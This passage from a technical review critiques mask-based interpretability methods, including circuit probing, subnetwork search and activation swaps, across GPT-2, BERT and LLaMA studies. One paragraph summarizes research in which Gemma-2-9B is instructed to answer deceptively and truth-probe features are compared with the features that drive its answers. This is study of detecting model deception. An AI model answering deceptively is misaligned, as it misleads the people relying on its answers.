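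Jiang then repeated the deletion, as in *Amnesic Probing*, until the accuracy of linear probes fell to chance or 100 directions had been deleted. In nine of ten cases on the same two tasks, the networks lost 78 to 98 percent of their accuracy above chance, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 percent. Removing one block's circuit from GPT-2 Medium may fail for the same reason as removing one direction.

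The results for GPT-2 Medium support Lepori and colleagues' warning that a failed search doesn't prove a computation is absent. A model that reliably chooses between "is" and "are" must determine the subject's number somehow, even if the search doesn't find where.

### Important neurons or number neurons?

The random subnetworks are the same size as the GPT-2 Small circuit but may be less important to the model. Suppose 60 of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 6 attention block are vital to everything the block does, and the search selects all 60 because grammatical number is one of the things they encode. The random subnetworks exclude the circuit's neurons, so they can't contain any of the 60. Removing a random subnetwork would then be harmless, as it was in the experiment, even though the circuit would not be specific to number.

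A circuit for an unrelated task would be a stronger control, and Li and Subramani used this comparison for their six tasks. Most of their circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks reduced accuracy more when removed than random parts of the same size and type did. But removing another task's circuit usually reduced accuracy almost as much. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit with one ranking method, and by 5.4 points more with the other.

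With circuits of single MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. This is encouraging for circuit probing, which also selects neurons. However, the main GPT-2 circuit consists of attention neurons, which Li and Subramani did not test individually. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits and also got mixed results. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

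As in *Break It Down*, setting weights to zero may also push later layers outside their normal range. Suppose a neuron's weights contribute 7 for plural subjects and 5 for singular ones. The difference of 2 carries the information about number, but zeroing the weights changes the contribution by 5 or 7. Replacing the contribution with its average, 6, would remove the same information with a change of 1. If the randomly chosen neurons usually contribute less, zeroing them will also do less damage for reasons unrelated to number. Jiang addressed a similar problem by deleting random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction, and this did almost no damage.

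Zeroing probably doesn't explain the whole effect in GPT-2. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed their top 1 percent of units, accuracy on the corresponding phenomenon fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Accuracy also fell more for the selected units than for random ones when units were set to averages instead of zero. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held with averages. But the effect of ablation ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma, so results from other models are a poor substitute for the same check on GPT-2.

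In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) interpret an ablation only if the model still gives well-formed answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to compare the features a truth probe uses with those the answer depends on. Only 12 features were in the top 100 for both. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

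The gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2 against 8.5 percent). Answers can also be well formed but shift mostly in one direction. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The GPT-2 circuit could likewise lower accuracy by pushing the model towards one verb, which is another reason to report singular and plural subjects separately. The token lists show that GPT-2 still produces sensible continuations without the circuit, but only for two prefixes.

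Jiang recommends training a new probe after every ablation. In GPT-2 Small, a new probe could probably still decode the subject's number after the layer 6 circuit is removed, because linear probes can decode it from earlier layers and the residual stream keeps what earlier blocks have added. The drop in accuracy would then mean that later layers depend on layer 6's contribution, even though the subject's number is still available. The ablations support this narrower claim much better than the claim that the circuit computes the subject's number.

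### NeuroSurgeon and larger models

Lepori and colleagues implemented circuit probing with their NeuroSurgeon toolkit, which works with models from the Hugging Face Transformers library, including GPT-2, BERT, ResNet and vision transformers. According to the toolkit's paper, users can train masks over weights or neurons with random gates or continuous sparsification, or delete the smallest weights as a simple baseline. A visualizer shows how one or two subnetworks are spread across the layers.

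No published study appears to have used circuit probing on a language model larger than GPT-2 Medium. One obstacle may be that every attention and MLP block needs its own mask for every variable. Each variable requires 24 masks in GPT-2 Small, 48 in GPT-2 Medium and 96 in GPT-2 XL, with each mask trained for 90 passes through the data if the settings stay the same. The gradient-based method that Yao and colleagues used on Pythia-1B scores all of a model's neurons for a given sentence in one backward pass, and researchers then need to test only the highest-ranked neurons by intervention.

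## Subnetworks that generalize better than the whole model

Removing part of a network can make it better at a task. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, then searched it for a subnetwork that translated better. On one kind of sentence missing from the model's training data, the full model got 47.0 percent right and a subnetwork got 91.4 percent. They infer that part of the model had developed a better solution than its output showed. But they trained the mask that selected the subnetwork on sentences of this kind, so the mask may have learned some of the solution itself. Two studies from 2024 used masks over whole attention heads, which can learn much less of a solution themselves.

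### Familiar phrases in new positions

In the training data, a prepositional phrase such as "on the table" only ever modifies a direct object. Two tests attach such phrases to other nouns:

| Test | Training sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | The child gave *the pen on the table* to Liam. | The friend gave *the girl in the room* a hat. |
| Subjects | The child broke *a cup on the table*. | *The friend in the room* broke a cup. |

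A network that has learned how a prepositional phrase combines with a noun should handle both tests, since the combination works the same way in every role. The second test also puts the phrase at the beginning of the sentence, where it never appears in training.

The model has three encoder layers, which process the English sentence, and three decoder layers, which generate the output. Kumon and Yanaka trained it from scratch because pretraining data would probably have included such sentences. They used 80,000 examples for translation and 80,000 for semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula that represents who did what to whom. An output counts as correct only if all of it is right. The table gives the average percentage of correct outputs over three runs, with the spread where it is more than one percentage point.

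| Task | Network | Ordinary test | Indirect objects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Full model | 99.9 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 0.0 |
| | Indirect-object subnetwork | 99.8 | 91.4 ± 3.0 | – |
| | Subject subnetwork | 96.5 ± 3.5 | – | 57.0 ± 18.8 |
| Parsing | Full model | 99.8 | 55.3 ± 4.1 | 0.1 |
| | Indirect-object subnetwork | 94.3 | 91.2 ± 5.5 | – |
| | Subject subnetwork | 98.3 | – | 12.4 ± 7.4 |

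Each subnetwork has its own mask, with the same random gates as the masks of Cao and colleagues. The improvement on indirect objects is large and consistent in both tasks. On subjects, the translation score varies so much over three runs that 57.0 is a rough estimate at best, and the parsing subnetwork still fails on most sentences.

### Erasing syntax from the subnetwork

Kumon and Yanaka call a solution compositional if it consistently builds its answer from the sentence's syntactic structure. To test whether the subnetworks do this, they erased syntactic information with LEACE and measured how many correct answers remained correct. They applied LEACE to each layer from first to last, so that every layer worked with activations that already lacked this information.

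The researchers separately erased syntactic information about where phrases begin and end (constituency) and about which word depends on which (dependency). They also tried narrower erasures. In "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", the narrowest removes only the labels that mark "in the room" as a phrase and "the girl in the room" as the larger phrase around it.

Erasing all constituency information reduced the indirect-object subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Erasing all dependency information did the same in parsing, but not in translation. The narrow erasures reduced accuracy less. A fully compositional solution should fail completely without the structure of the modified indirect object, so Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork also has another way to get these sentences right.

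They don't identify this other way. In translation, it could be a word-order rule. Japanese puts such modifiers before the noun, so a network could move "in the room" in front of whatever noun it follows, without working out the sentence's structure.

The narrow erasure, which removes only what distinguishes modified indirect objects from everything else, may also have missed some of the structure. A compositional network should represent "the girl in the room" similarly whether it is a subject, a direct object or an indirect object, so part of this shared representation could survive the erasure. Kumon and Yanaka base their conclusion on the narrow erasure, but they also erased the modification of all noun phrases at once, which tests this possibility better.

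Their comparison of the two tasks is confusing. They report that erasing syntax did less damage in parsing than in translation, but infer that the models relied on syntax more in parsing. In this experiment, less damage should mean less reliance.

For subjects, the narrow erasure lowered accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency information, so the subnetwork's correct answers seem to depend on the right structure. Erasing information about the modification of direct objects instead raised accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka think the subnetwork had overfitted to phrases on direct objects. The increase is evidence of a hidden ability, because LEACE doesn't train anything to produce correct translations or formulas.

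After the erasure, linear probes labelled every word correctly in at most 9.7 percent of sentences. Some syntactic information could still remain, because this check is lenient. A probe with an independent chance of about 60 percent of labelling each word correctly would get all of a ten-word sentence right only 0.6 percent of the time.

The second check, which is more convincing, tests whether the erasure also destroyed the meanings of words, by training a linear classifier to translate each content word from the encoder's output. For the indirect-object subnetwork, the classifier translated all the content words correctly in 87.9 percent of sentences before the erasure, 83.8 percent after constituency was erased and 89.3 percent after dependency was erased. A general loss of vocabulary therefore can't explain why accuracy on whole sentences fell almost to zero.

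### When the two solutions appear

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the search and the erasures on copies of the model saved during its 500 passes through the training data. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy on indirect objects kept rising until the end, while the full model's rose only slightly. But when they erased the syntactic information, the subnetwork's accuracy hardly changed after pass 200. They conclude that the model learned the non-compositional solution early and added a compositional one gradually.

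The timing depends on what the masks measure. Each saved copy of the model gets a newly trained mask, and later weights may be easier to adapt to indirect objects. The subnetwork's accuracy would then rise even if no part of the model already handled these sentences.

Another experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't need a mask. The researchers trained new models on extra sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who slept", modify direct and indirect objects. These sentences include modified indirect objects, but the modifier is never a prepositional phrase. The full model's accuracy on the indirect-object test rose by about 40 percent in both tasks. When the researchers erased the structure of modified indirect objects, accuracy was only slightly higher than in the original models after the same erasure. Most of the improvement therefore depends on syntax, which is good evidence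 that this architecture can learn a more compositional solution from suitable data.

### A mask trained on the answers

Kumon and Yanaka split the 30,000 examples of the new sentence type into two parts, one to train the mask and the other to test the subnetwork. The mask therefore could not have memorized the test sentences, but both parts have the same structure. The network's own training data contained no prepositional phrases on indirect objects, while the mask was trained on thousands of such examples with correct answers.

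Fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples would probably raise its accuracy too, but we wouldn't conclude that the model already had the ability. Kumon and Yanaka rely on Cao and colleagues' claim that a mask learns little by itself, but the evidence for that claim comes from masks over neurons. Kumon and Yanaka's formula masks each weight separately, and their masks keep roughly 50 to 70 percent of the weights in each layer. At these densities, even an efficient code uses 0.88 to 1 bit per weight to record the mask, so the penalty on kept weights hardly limits how much the mask can store.

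The difficulty also affects the conclusion about the non-compositional solution. A mask trained on one sentence type can succeed with a shortcut that works only for that type. If some accuracy remains after syntax is erased, the shortcut may come from the mask rather than from the model's original training.

The results on subjects are the study's best evidence that a mask can't learn just any task. The parsing mask had the same kind of help there but reached only 12.4 percent, so its performance must depend heavily on the model's weights. But this doesn't show that the weights already contained a solution for indirect objects. The full model got about half of those sentences right and almost none of the sentences with modified subjects, so the mask had much less left to learn for indirect objects.

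Experiments on BERT show how much the mask's training data can matter. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. MNLI pairs that share many words usually have the answer "yes", and models come to rely on this overlap. A second collection, HANS, contains pairs for which word overlap is misleading, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

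When Liu and colleagues trained weight masks on MNLI alone, the subnetworks did slightly better on HANS than the full model. When they added the 30,000 HANS training examples, subnetworks with 20 to 70 percent of the weights removed reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the HANS test set. Liu and colleagues describe this result as an upper bound and conclude that even a biased BERT contains almost unbiased subnetworks.

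But masks trained on the same combined data also did very well on HANS when applied to a BERT that had never been fine-tuned for the task. Much of the solution in that case must have come from the mask, so a high score on HANS is poor evidence that fine-tuning produced an unbiased subnetwork.

Liu and colleagues also tried an intermediate approach, in which they trained the masks on MNLI but used a second, simple model to identify pairs that can be classified correctly from word overlap alone, and gave those pairs less influence. For BERT-large, removing half of the weights this way raised accuracy on HANS from 69.4 to 75.4 percent, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.8 to 85.5 percent. They used no HANS pairs to train the masks, although their knowledge of the bias still guided the search. The six-point gain is modest, but it is easier to attribute to the weights than a jump to nearly 100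 percent.

The idea is older than these language studies. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on digits whose colours were a misleading clue to the answer. They then used data with the same distribution as the test data to search for a subnetwork that recognized the digits themselves. In their later experiments, they call a search with this extra information an "oracle". The term would also suit the masks that Kumon and Yanaka trained.

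### Two rules in one network

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, also trained masks on the generalization data, but with far fewer switches and examples. Their main task was to turn statements into questions. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ only on sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

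- Linear rule: "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"
- Hierarchical rule: "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

No question in the training data distinguishes the rules. The network is a language model with six layers of eight attention heads, trained from scratch, and the score is how often it begins the question with the correct auxiliary. After 15,000 training steps, it got 30 percent of the distinguishing sentences right. The researchers froze this network and trained masks over its 48 heads in three ways:

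| Data for the mask | Goal on distinguishing sentences | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | none | 23 |
| 100 distinguishing sentences | correct auxiliary | 100 |
| Training data and 100 distinguishing sentences | wrong auxiliary | 0 |

The third subnetwork still got every ordinary question right. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the network contains subnetworks for both rules. They could find the linear one after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network was right only 5 percent of the time. They could still find both through most of the remaining training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

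Like the masks of Kumon and Yanaka, the second mask was trained on examples of the right answers, but it had much less room to store them. There are four possible auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"), so each answer takes two bits, and 48 switches could store at most 24 answers. A mask that succeeds on thousands of sentences must therefore rely on something systematic in the network.

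The third result is weaker evidence for a linear rule, because its mask only had to make the network wrong. Choosing "do" instead of "does" would lower the score to zero, as would choosing "doesn't". The study's experiments on verb agreement also found subnetworks for both rules, and they don't have this weakness, because a verb there is either singular or plural and the wrong form is the one the linear rule gives.

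Masks on random networks failed in all three searches, but Ahuja and colleagues also ran a much better control, using a fully trained network that was good at the task. They trained this network with 10,000 extra examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, then searched it for a linear subnetwork using a mask with the same number of switches. The search failed with all 128 combinations of settings they tried. Accuracy on the distinguishing sentences never fell below 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing randomly among four auxiliaries.

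The reverse control also worked. When the extra examples fit only the linear rule, no mask produced a subnetwork that got both ordinary and distinguishing sentences right. Late in training, some masks raised accuracy on the distinguishing sentences, but their accuracy on ordinary questions was very low. A subnetwork that always moved the *last* auxiliary would show this pattern, since the last auxiliary is correct in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" but wrong in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". On the distinguishing sentences alone, such a shortcut could look like the hierarchical rule.

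These two controls show that the masks could find a rule only when the training data was consistent with it. They don't show that each rule uses separate parts of the model, since two subnetworks can share attention heads.

A coarse mask can also miss abilities. In models with one head per layer, both searches failed on average, although the full model got about 70 percent of the distinguishing sentences right. Ahuja and colleagues leave the cause open. One likely reason is that keeping or removing six whole heads allows only 64 subnetworks, and perhaps none of them separates the rules.

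### Masks that never saw the harder test

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested its subnetworks on HANS. They selected each subnetwork with a mask of 156 switches, one for each attention head and MLP block, and replaced the outputs of removed parts with average activations. They trained each mask, without HANS answers, to keep the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's while removing a set share of the parts. They masked whole heads and blocks partly because masks over single weights can be flexible enough to produce behaviour completely different from the original model's.

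They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds. With half of the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS varied widely. The table shows how two of these subnetworks scored on two kinds of HANS sentence pair. The first kind swaps subject and object, as in the example with the doctor. An example of the second kind is "If the artist slept, the actor ran" paired with "The actor ran". In both kinds, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

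| Network | Subject and object swapped | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5 | 50.2 |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4 | 18.0 |
| Full model without three shared heads | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Subnetwork 5 beats the full model by 17 points on the second kind of pair without using any HANS answers. But it is the best of 12 on these pairs and does far worse on the first kind. It may not interpret "if" any more accurately, since a subnetwork that answers "doesn't follow" more readily after "if" would also score higher. No subnetwork with more than 30 percent of its parts removed generalized as well as the full model on average. With 70 percent removed, almost all of them failed on HANS while still getting 74 to 76 percent of MNLI right.

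Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both sizes, although Bhaskar and colleagues had expected separate subnetworks, some relying on word overlap and others generalizing. Twelve random subnetworks of the smaller size would share about 0.00008 heads on average. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences, which suggests that they detect overlap, so the researchers call all nine the "heuristic core".

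But the full model also needs these heads to generalize. Removing three of them cut accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7 to 3.6 percent, but accuracy on MNLI only from 83.3 to 80.4. Bhaskar and colleagues propose that BERT first learns to detect overlap and then adds heads that use this information to identify when overlap is misleading. As BERT learned to generalize, it took a larger subnetwork to match its performance on HANS, which fits this account better than a switch from one complete subnetwork to another.

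The pattern was similar for RoBERTa. In GPT-2, removing more parts raised average accuracy on the "if" pairs, from 26.9 percent with 40 percent removed to 33.9 percent with 60 percent removed. The full GPT-2 scored 47.4 percent, and the best of the 12 smaller subnetworks scored 51.9 percent. So subnetworks can beat the whole model even when the harder test isn't used to find them. In these experiments, though, they did so only on particular kinds of sentence, and by much less than the 44 points in Kumon and Yanaka's translation test.

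### Separating finding from learning

Several controls could show how much of the 91.4 percent was already in the translation model. The simplest is to train a mask only on the original training data and test it on modified indirect objects. If the masked model did much better than the full model, the improvement couldn't come from examples of the new structure. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because training on ordinary sentences doesn't select for a subnetwork that generalizes better.

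A second control would test the mask on a structure it wasn't trained on. If the mask uncovered a general way of handling modified nouns, the indirect-object subnetwork should also do better on "The friend gave the girl who slept a hat". Kumon and Yanaka already had such sentences for their relative-clause experiment. They could also have tested each subnetwork on the other's task, but they report no such scores.

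The mask could also learn a wrong rule. Suppose a new mask had to translate "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat" as if the hat were in the room. If it reached 90 percent as easily as the original mask did, the original mask's correct answers would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. If it failed with the same number of examples, the original result would be much more convincing. This would be a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, but with a consistent rule instead of random labels.

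Using fewer switches would also help. A standard model of this design has 36 attention heads, 12 in the encoder and 24 in the decoder. A mask over those heads could not store a detailed translation rule, so a large gain from 100 examples would be strong evidence that the model already had most of the solution. A failure would be less informative, as in the one-head models of Ahuja and colleagues, because the solution might depend on weights spread across all the heads.

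## Masks that locate a variable by changing its value

Circuit probing can remove a variable from a model but can't give it a different value, a limit that Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. They could delete the neurons in GPT-2 Small that seem to carry the subject's number, but they couldn't change that number from plural to singular and check whether "are" became "is". This is because nobody knows how several circuits inside one block combine to produce the block's output, so there is no clean way to replace one circuit's contribution.

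In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) learned a mask that does exchange values. The mask selects from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, whose separate contributions to the residual stream are easy to exchange. In LLaMA-13B, Meta's 40-layer language model, they found ten components that appear to look up the value of a variable in simple arithmetic.

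### Swapping compared with ablation

In the network that computed a² + b modulo 113, removing the neurons that circuit probing had selected for b² ruined the answers, even though the task does not require b². Swapping in activations from another input could have exposed the wrong label. Modulo 113, 5 and 108 have the same square, so neurons that carry b² should have the same activations for both. When a is 3 and b is 5, the answer is 14. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from an input where b is 108 should leave the answer at 14 if they carry b², but change it to 4 if they carry b itself.

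An ablation tests only whether answers get worse, while a swap, like those in alignment search, tests for a particular answer that a damaged model would rarely give by accident. A swap also gives every component a value that it produces for some input, instead of zero, although the combination of old and new values may never occur in normal use.

### One sum and two requirements

Suppose the prompt defines x as 63 and y as 21 and asks for x + y. Davies and colleagues hypothesized that some components copy the value of x to the last token, where the model combines it with y. The same components should do this whether the model then adds or subtracts.

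They turned the hypothesis into two requirements, which they call desiderata. If the components receive their activations from a second prompt with a different x, the model should give the second prompt's answer. If the second prompt instead has the same numbers but a different operation, the model should keep its original answer. The table shows what would happen to the original answer, 84, depending on what the swapped components carry.

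| What the components carry | Activations from 35 + 21 | Activations from 63 − 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of x | 56 | 84 |
| The operation | 84 | 42 |
| The finished answer | 56 | 42 |
| Nothing relevant | 84 | 84 |
| **Required answer** | **56** | **84** |

Components that carry x meet both requirements, but so would components that carry both x and y, because y is 21 in every prompt. A prompt with 35 + 14 would separate these cases, since swapping x alone should give 56 and swapping both should give 49. The method allows such a test, where the required answer can differ from the answers to both prompts, but the experiment used only those two requirements.

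To learn the mask, the researchers gave each component a number w between 0 and 1 and replaced its output at the last token with

w · v + (1 − w) · v′

Here v is the component's output for the original prompt, including the effects of any swaps in earlier layers, and v′ is its output for the second prompt. A component keeps its output v when w = 1 and takes v′ when w = 0. Training adjusts the w values so that the model ranks the required answer above the other prompt's answer, with a penalty that discourages swapping many components. After training, each w is set to 0 or 1, which usually made little difference to the results.

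### Ten components of LLaMA-13B

The mask had 1,640 switches, with one for each of the 40 heads and one for the MLP block in each of the 40 layers. Davies and colleagues trained it on 90 addition and subtraction examples, then tested it on 90 others and on multiplication, which was absent from the training examples. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's answer had the required first digit.

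| Components swapped | New x, addition or subtraction | Switch between + and − | New x, multiplication | Switch between + and × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Ten, trained only to change x | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
| Ten, trained on both requirements | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

The 18 and 11 percent measured without any swap are mostly coincidence, because two answers can share a first digit. The intact model answers correctly 91 and 93 percent of the time, which sets a practical ceiling for the second requirement.

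Both requirements are necessary. The mask trained on only one changed the answer even more reliably when x changed, but it also changed the answer when only the operation changed. It selected ten MLP blocks, nearly all in layers 27 to 36. Davies and colleagues think these blocks write the finished answer, as in the third row of the worked example.

The mask trained on both requirements selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and the MLP block in layer 27. That block also belongs to the other mask, so it may carry part of the answer instead of x. The best evidence that the rest of the selection is right is the 91 percent for multiplication in the last column. Transfer to multiplication problems with a new x is weaker evidence, because even the mask that apparently found the finished answer transferred to them.

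The experiment scores only the first digit, so it supports the claim that these components carry information about x, but not that they carry its exact value. If they carried only the tens digit of x, replacing 63 with 35 would make the model compute 33 + 21 = 54, which starts with the same digit as 35 + 21 = 56.

Davies and colleagues also varied the penalty and found that the mask needed about ten components to satisfy both requirements well. With fewer, the model often failed to use the new x, perhaps because several heads carry x to the last token and the unswapped ones still supply the old value. Unlike circuit probing, this mask can swap heads in different layers together.

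*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used the same method for a narrower purpose, studying a known circuit in Llama-7B for entity tracking, such as tracking which object is in which box. It used masks to find which of the circuit's heads move information about position and which move information about the object itself, then compared how well those groups of heads worked in the original model and in fine-tuned versions.

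### How much the hypothesis must predict

An ablation needs only a label for each input, such as "plural", whereas a swap needs pairs of inputs and a hypothesis that gives the correct output for every pair. Nobody has such a hypothesis for language modelling as a whole.

For many questions a much smaller hypothesis is enough, because it only has to predict the outputs that the researcher scores. For example, it may have to predict whether GPT-2 prefers "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but not how the model ranks all the other words. If a set of components carries the subject's number, replacing their activations with those from "The key to the cabinet" should make the model prefer "is", while replacing them with those from "The keys to the cabinets" should leave its preference for "are" unchanged.

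Other variables are harder to test by changing their value. A model may represent whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, but it is hard to say which word should come next if only that value changes. Circuit probing could still look for a circuit whose outputs group by sarcasm and measure what happens when that circuit is removed.

### Masks against learned rotations

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared several methods for locating variables by swapping. Their masks select individual numbers in an activation vector at one layer and token, not whole heads and MLP blocks. One formula describes the main methods:

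new vector = φ⁻¹( m ⊙ φ(h) + (1 − m) ⊙ φ(h′) )

The vector h comes from the original input, and h′ comes from the second input. The function φ rewrites a vector in new coordinates, m determines which coordinates keep their original values, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. For a plain mask, φ leaves the vector unchanged and m is learned. For alignment search, φ is the learned rotation. The simplest baseline replaces the whole vector without any learning.

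One of the benchmark's variables is the carry in addition. The model should carry a 1 when it adds 17 + 25 to get 42, but 30 + 47 has no carry. If the swapped coordinates hold only the carry, replacing their values in the first sum with those from the second should change the first answer to 32.

The multiple-choice tasks separate the position of the correct answer from its letter. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D, and the second question labels its options P to S, with Q as the correct answer. Swapping in the position of the second question's answer should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while swapping in the letter should make it answer Q.

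The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The prompts for the colour questions contain the answer ("A box is brown"). The science questions come from a school-level test. For cities, the aim is to change one fact about a city, such as its continent, without changing others.

| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Mask | Alignment search |
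|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 60 (99) | 78 (100) |
| Answer position, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 76 (88) |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |
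| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |

There are 18 combinations of variable and model, including those for the answer letter and the language of a city. Averaged over layers, the mask scored higher than the whole vector in all 18, and alignment search scored higher than the mask in 17. The overall averages are 49 percent for the whole vector, 63 percent for the mask and 73 percent for alignment search. Mueller and colleagues conclude that individual neurons can be useful units of analysis, but that other directions in activation space are generally better.

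Some of the scores are weaker than they look because changing nothing would be right about half of the time, as would replacing everything. This is because half of the city prompts ask about the fact that the swap should change, and half ask about another fact. The mask's 53 percent for countries is therefore a very weak result, only slightly above this baseline.

The best-layer scores can also be misleading. For the answer letter, replacing the whole vector worked 99 or 100 percent of the time at the best layer in every model, so a high score there doesn't show that training a mask helped. Averages can mislead in the opposite way. On the colour questions in Qwen, the mask averaged 46 percent and alignment search averaged 86 percent, although they found the answer letter almost equally well at their best layers (94 and 95 percent).

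No method convincingly located the variable for the carried 1. Results on Gemma were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly. They also tried masks over principal components and over sparse autoencoder features, but neither generally beat a mask over the original neurons.

A separate test used GPT-2 Small, which must complete "John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researchers tried to separate the position of John's name from the name itself in the outputs of four attention heads. They measured the squared error in predicting the model's preference between the names, so lower is better. For position, the error was 2.22 with the mask, 2.20 with alignment search, and 2.45 when replacing whole heads. For the name, the errors were 2.35, 2.08, and 2.82, respectively.

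Later entries improved on alignment search, but none included a new mask. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from one team that both add non-linear functions to alignment search. For facts about cities in Llama, the simpler method averaged 84 percent for continents (compared with 75 for ordinary alignment search), 70 for countries (compared with 58) and 72 for languages (compared with 63). For the carried 1, it scored 53, no better than the earlier 54. Arad and colleagues warn that researchers need more controls, because a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

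### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if φ can be any reversible function, this problem can arise with any algorithm for the network's task, because some φ makes every swap produce the predicted answer. The theorem assumes that the network solves its task, has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps, and receives inputs from a countable set, such as all finite texts. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that suitable activations in any layer can produce every possible output.

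The proof uses φ as a lookup table. Since the activations still identify the input, φ can compute the value of any variable and store it in chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ converts the new combination of coordinates into a vector that makes the network give the required answer. There are always enough unused vectors, because there are uncountably many possible vectors and only countably many possible inputs.

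A function that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The task was again to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. With a non-linear φ, swaps gave the predicted name 100 percent of the time, even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-weight model, a linear φ came close to this only after the model was trained.

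The random model no longer succeeded when the test sentences contained names missing from the mapping's training data. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping still worked perfectly with new names, and the linear one worked reasonably well. Testing on new material can therefore reveal when a mapping has learned the answers itself, but the theorem means that a high score alone is never enough evidence.

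The theorem does not cover a plain mask, because a mask only chooses which input each number or component comes from and cannot rewrite the activations. Sutter and colleagues tested the closest equivalent, choosing neurons without changing their coordinates, in a small network that compared two pairs of vectors. This generally gave the lowest scores, while the most flexible mappings exceeded 80 percent even on random networks. But they chose the neurons one at a time, so a better search might have found a better set.

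The LLaMA mask also has little room to store answers. Specifying which ten of the 1,640 components to swap takes about 85 bits with an efficient code. Each first digit takes about 3.2 bits, so the mask could store the first digits of at most 27 answers. It couldn't succeed on 84 percent of new problems unless it relied on something systematic in LLaMA.

The benchmark's masks have more adjustable entries. Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, so a mask over them can store up to 4,096 bits, while the correct positions for all 110 colour questions in the training set take only 220 bits. A mask with enough entries can pick out a capable subnetwork even in a random network, so the small number of components in LLaMA's mask isn't evidence that these larger masks locate the variable. Their scores on new questions are better evidence, especially if those questions differ from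 the training questions in more than wording.
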